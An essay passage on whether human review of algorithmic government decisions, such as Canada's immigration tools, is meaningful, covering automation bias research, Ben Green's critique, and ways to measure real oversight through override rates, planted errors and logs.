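In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check AI-generated suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged, which made disagreeing more work. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while extra pay had no consistent effect.

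An officer can sign a refusal drafted by software in a moment, but rejecting it means reading the file again and writing something else. A department could reduce this imbalance by asking officers to write a sentence about the applicant's best evidence before they see the draft, whatever they then decide.

Doctors and online volunteers may behave differently from visa officers, and newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o. But better models would not necessarily make reviewers more useful, because an officer has even less reason to look carefully at a file when the program has been right about the previous 99.

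### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, thinks rules that require human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, for reasons much like those in the experiments. He also argues that the policies make faulty or controversial tools seem legitimate. A government that would struggle to defend a tool on its merits can reply that a human makes the final decision, and can blame that human when something goes wrong.

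Wisconsin's Supreme Court reasoned somewhat like this about secret risk scores in *Loomis*, as did IRCC in its answers about its work permit tools. The department predicted that the tools would have little impact on applicants, largely because officers make all the refusals. This prediction lowered the tools' score and helped keep them at a level where the Directive does not require a human decision.

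Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts a tool, that an algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed human oversight works in practice. The public could then review this evidence, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead. He does not want governments to remove the human and let software decide.

One reply is that Green's evidence is about badly designed oversight. The EDPS, the European Union's data protection supervisor, says in its *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026) that effectiveness depends heavily on design and that riskier systems need more formal checks. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), suggests assuming that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or biased and building institutions that check them too. The experiments partly support this reply, since experienced radiologists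 resisted more errors and the Wisconsin judges kept their own view.

Even poor review can be better than none. Michigan's fraud findings were wrong about half as often when staff had taken part as when they had not. If the state had dropped its human checks because they were weak, it would probably have accused more innocent people. But Michigan's experience also supports Green, because a procedure that was still wrong almost half the time would have satisfied a rule that merely required staff involvement.

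Green and his critics both want evidence that a particular check works, but they disagree about what should happen when there is none. Green says the agency should not use the tool. That seems right for refusals and fraud accusations, because the agency, unlike the applicant, has the files and usage logs. It seems too strict for a tool that only sorts applications or approves routine ones, where a failed check rarely does more than delay an applicant.

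Reviewers also cannot correct some faults. Idaho's hearing officers could not have fixed a budget formula built on bad data, however carefully they read the files. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cautions that adding a person does not by itself ensure better outcomes.

### How to tell whether review is real

The obvious measure of whether officials correct a program is the override rate, the share of its recommendations that they reject. A rate of zero over many cases suggests that they don't correct it, as with the officials who never rejected one of ChatGPT's answers about humanities grants. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, an officer who accepts 200 in a row has probably missed about 20 mistakes.

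A higher rate is harder to interpret. In an invented example, a program recommends refusing 1,000 people, and 100 of those recommendations are wrong. One officer reads carefully, while another rejects every tenth recommendation without reading anything:

| | Careful officer | Careless officer |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations rejected | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong refusals prevented | 80 | About 10 |
| Correct refusals prevented | 20 | About 90 |

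Reviewers' overrides can be unfair. Kentucky passed a law in 2011 that made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges departed from this default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate scores.

An agency therefore has to find out which recommendations were wrong. One method is to plant files with known errors among the real ones, much as airport security systems test staff by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of bags. If an officer catches 10 of 50 planted errors, the agency learns, without harming any applicant, that the check mostly fails.

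Another method is to have someone decide a sample of cases again from the beginning. IRCC's *Peer review of the International Experience Canada work permit eligibility model* describes such a check on a program that mainly serves young people. Twice a week, the system selects random applications for staff to assess fully by hand, partly to prevent officers from relying too much on the automation. This design is good if the staff cannot see what the software decided. If they can, their agreement may reflect automation bias. The model can only approve eligibility, so refusals that officers write with Chinook's help would need a separate, similar check.

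The Canadian government's 2024 draft would have required departments to document human overrides, complaints and unexpected effects, and to use those records to correct problems. *Human review*, part of the audit toolkit from the ICO, Britain's privacy regulator, also recommends recording the reasons for each override. A judge could also use such a log to test a claim like the one in Kémy Adé's refusal letter, that an officer had verified the AI-generated content.

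Time per file is easier to measure, and a very short time can show that an officer did not read everything. A study plan of 2,400 words, for instance, would take an ordinary reader about ten minutes. A long time is weaker evidence of careful reading, since people leave files open while they do something else, and officers who know about the measure could do so on purpose. The measurement also has to cover time spent in every system the officer used, including Chinook as well as the main database.

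Reviewers need access to the full file and a reason to open it. A reviewer who sees only the facts the program used can check its calculations but cannot notice what it left out, such as Kimia Khosravi's plan for a hotel. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that guidance the authority issued in July 2025 requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those beyond the algorithm's inputs. An agency can check how often officers open the original documents before they accept a refusal, and whether they do so less often as the day goes on.

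It also matters when the person gets involved. Officers wrote the rules for IRCC's work permit tools, but that does not mean an officer considered each applicant. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the British regulator ICO, makes this point about recruitment software, because the people who design a tool finish their work long before it affects any particular person.

Finally, the reviewer must be free to disagree. The law firm Stevens & Bolton emphasises, in its discussion of the regulator's draft guidance of March 2026, that a reviewer needs real authority and the power to override the system. Formal authority may not be enough if officers have to meet a daily quota, or if they need a manager's permission to reject a recommendation but not to accept one. Most officers will probably learn to agree with the software if disagreeing harms their careers, so an agency could compare the performance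 reviews of officers who often disagree with those of officers who rarely do.
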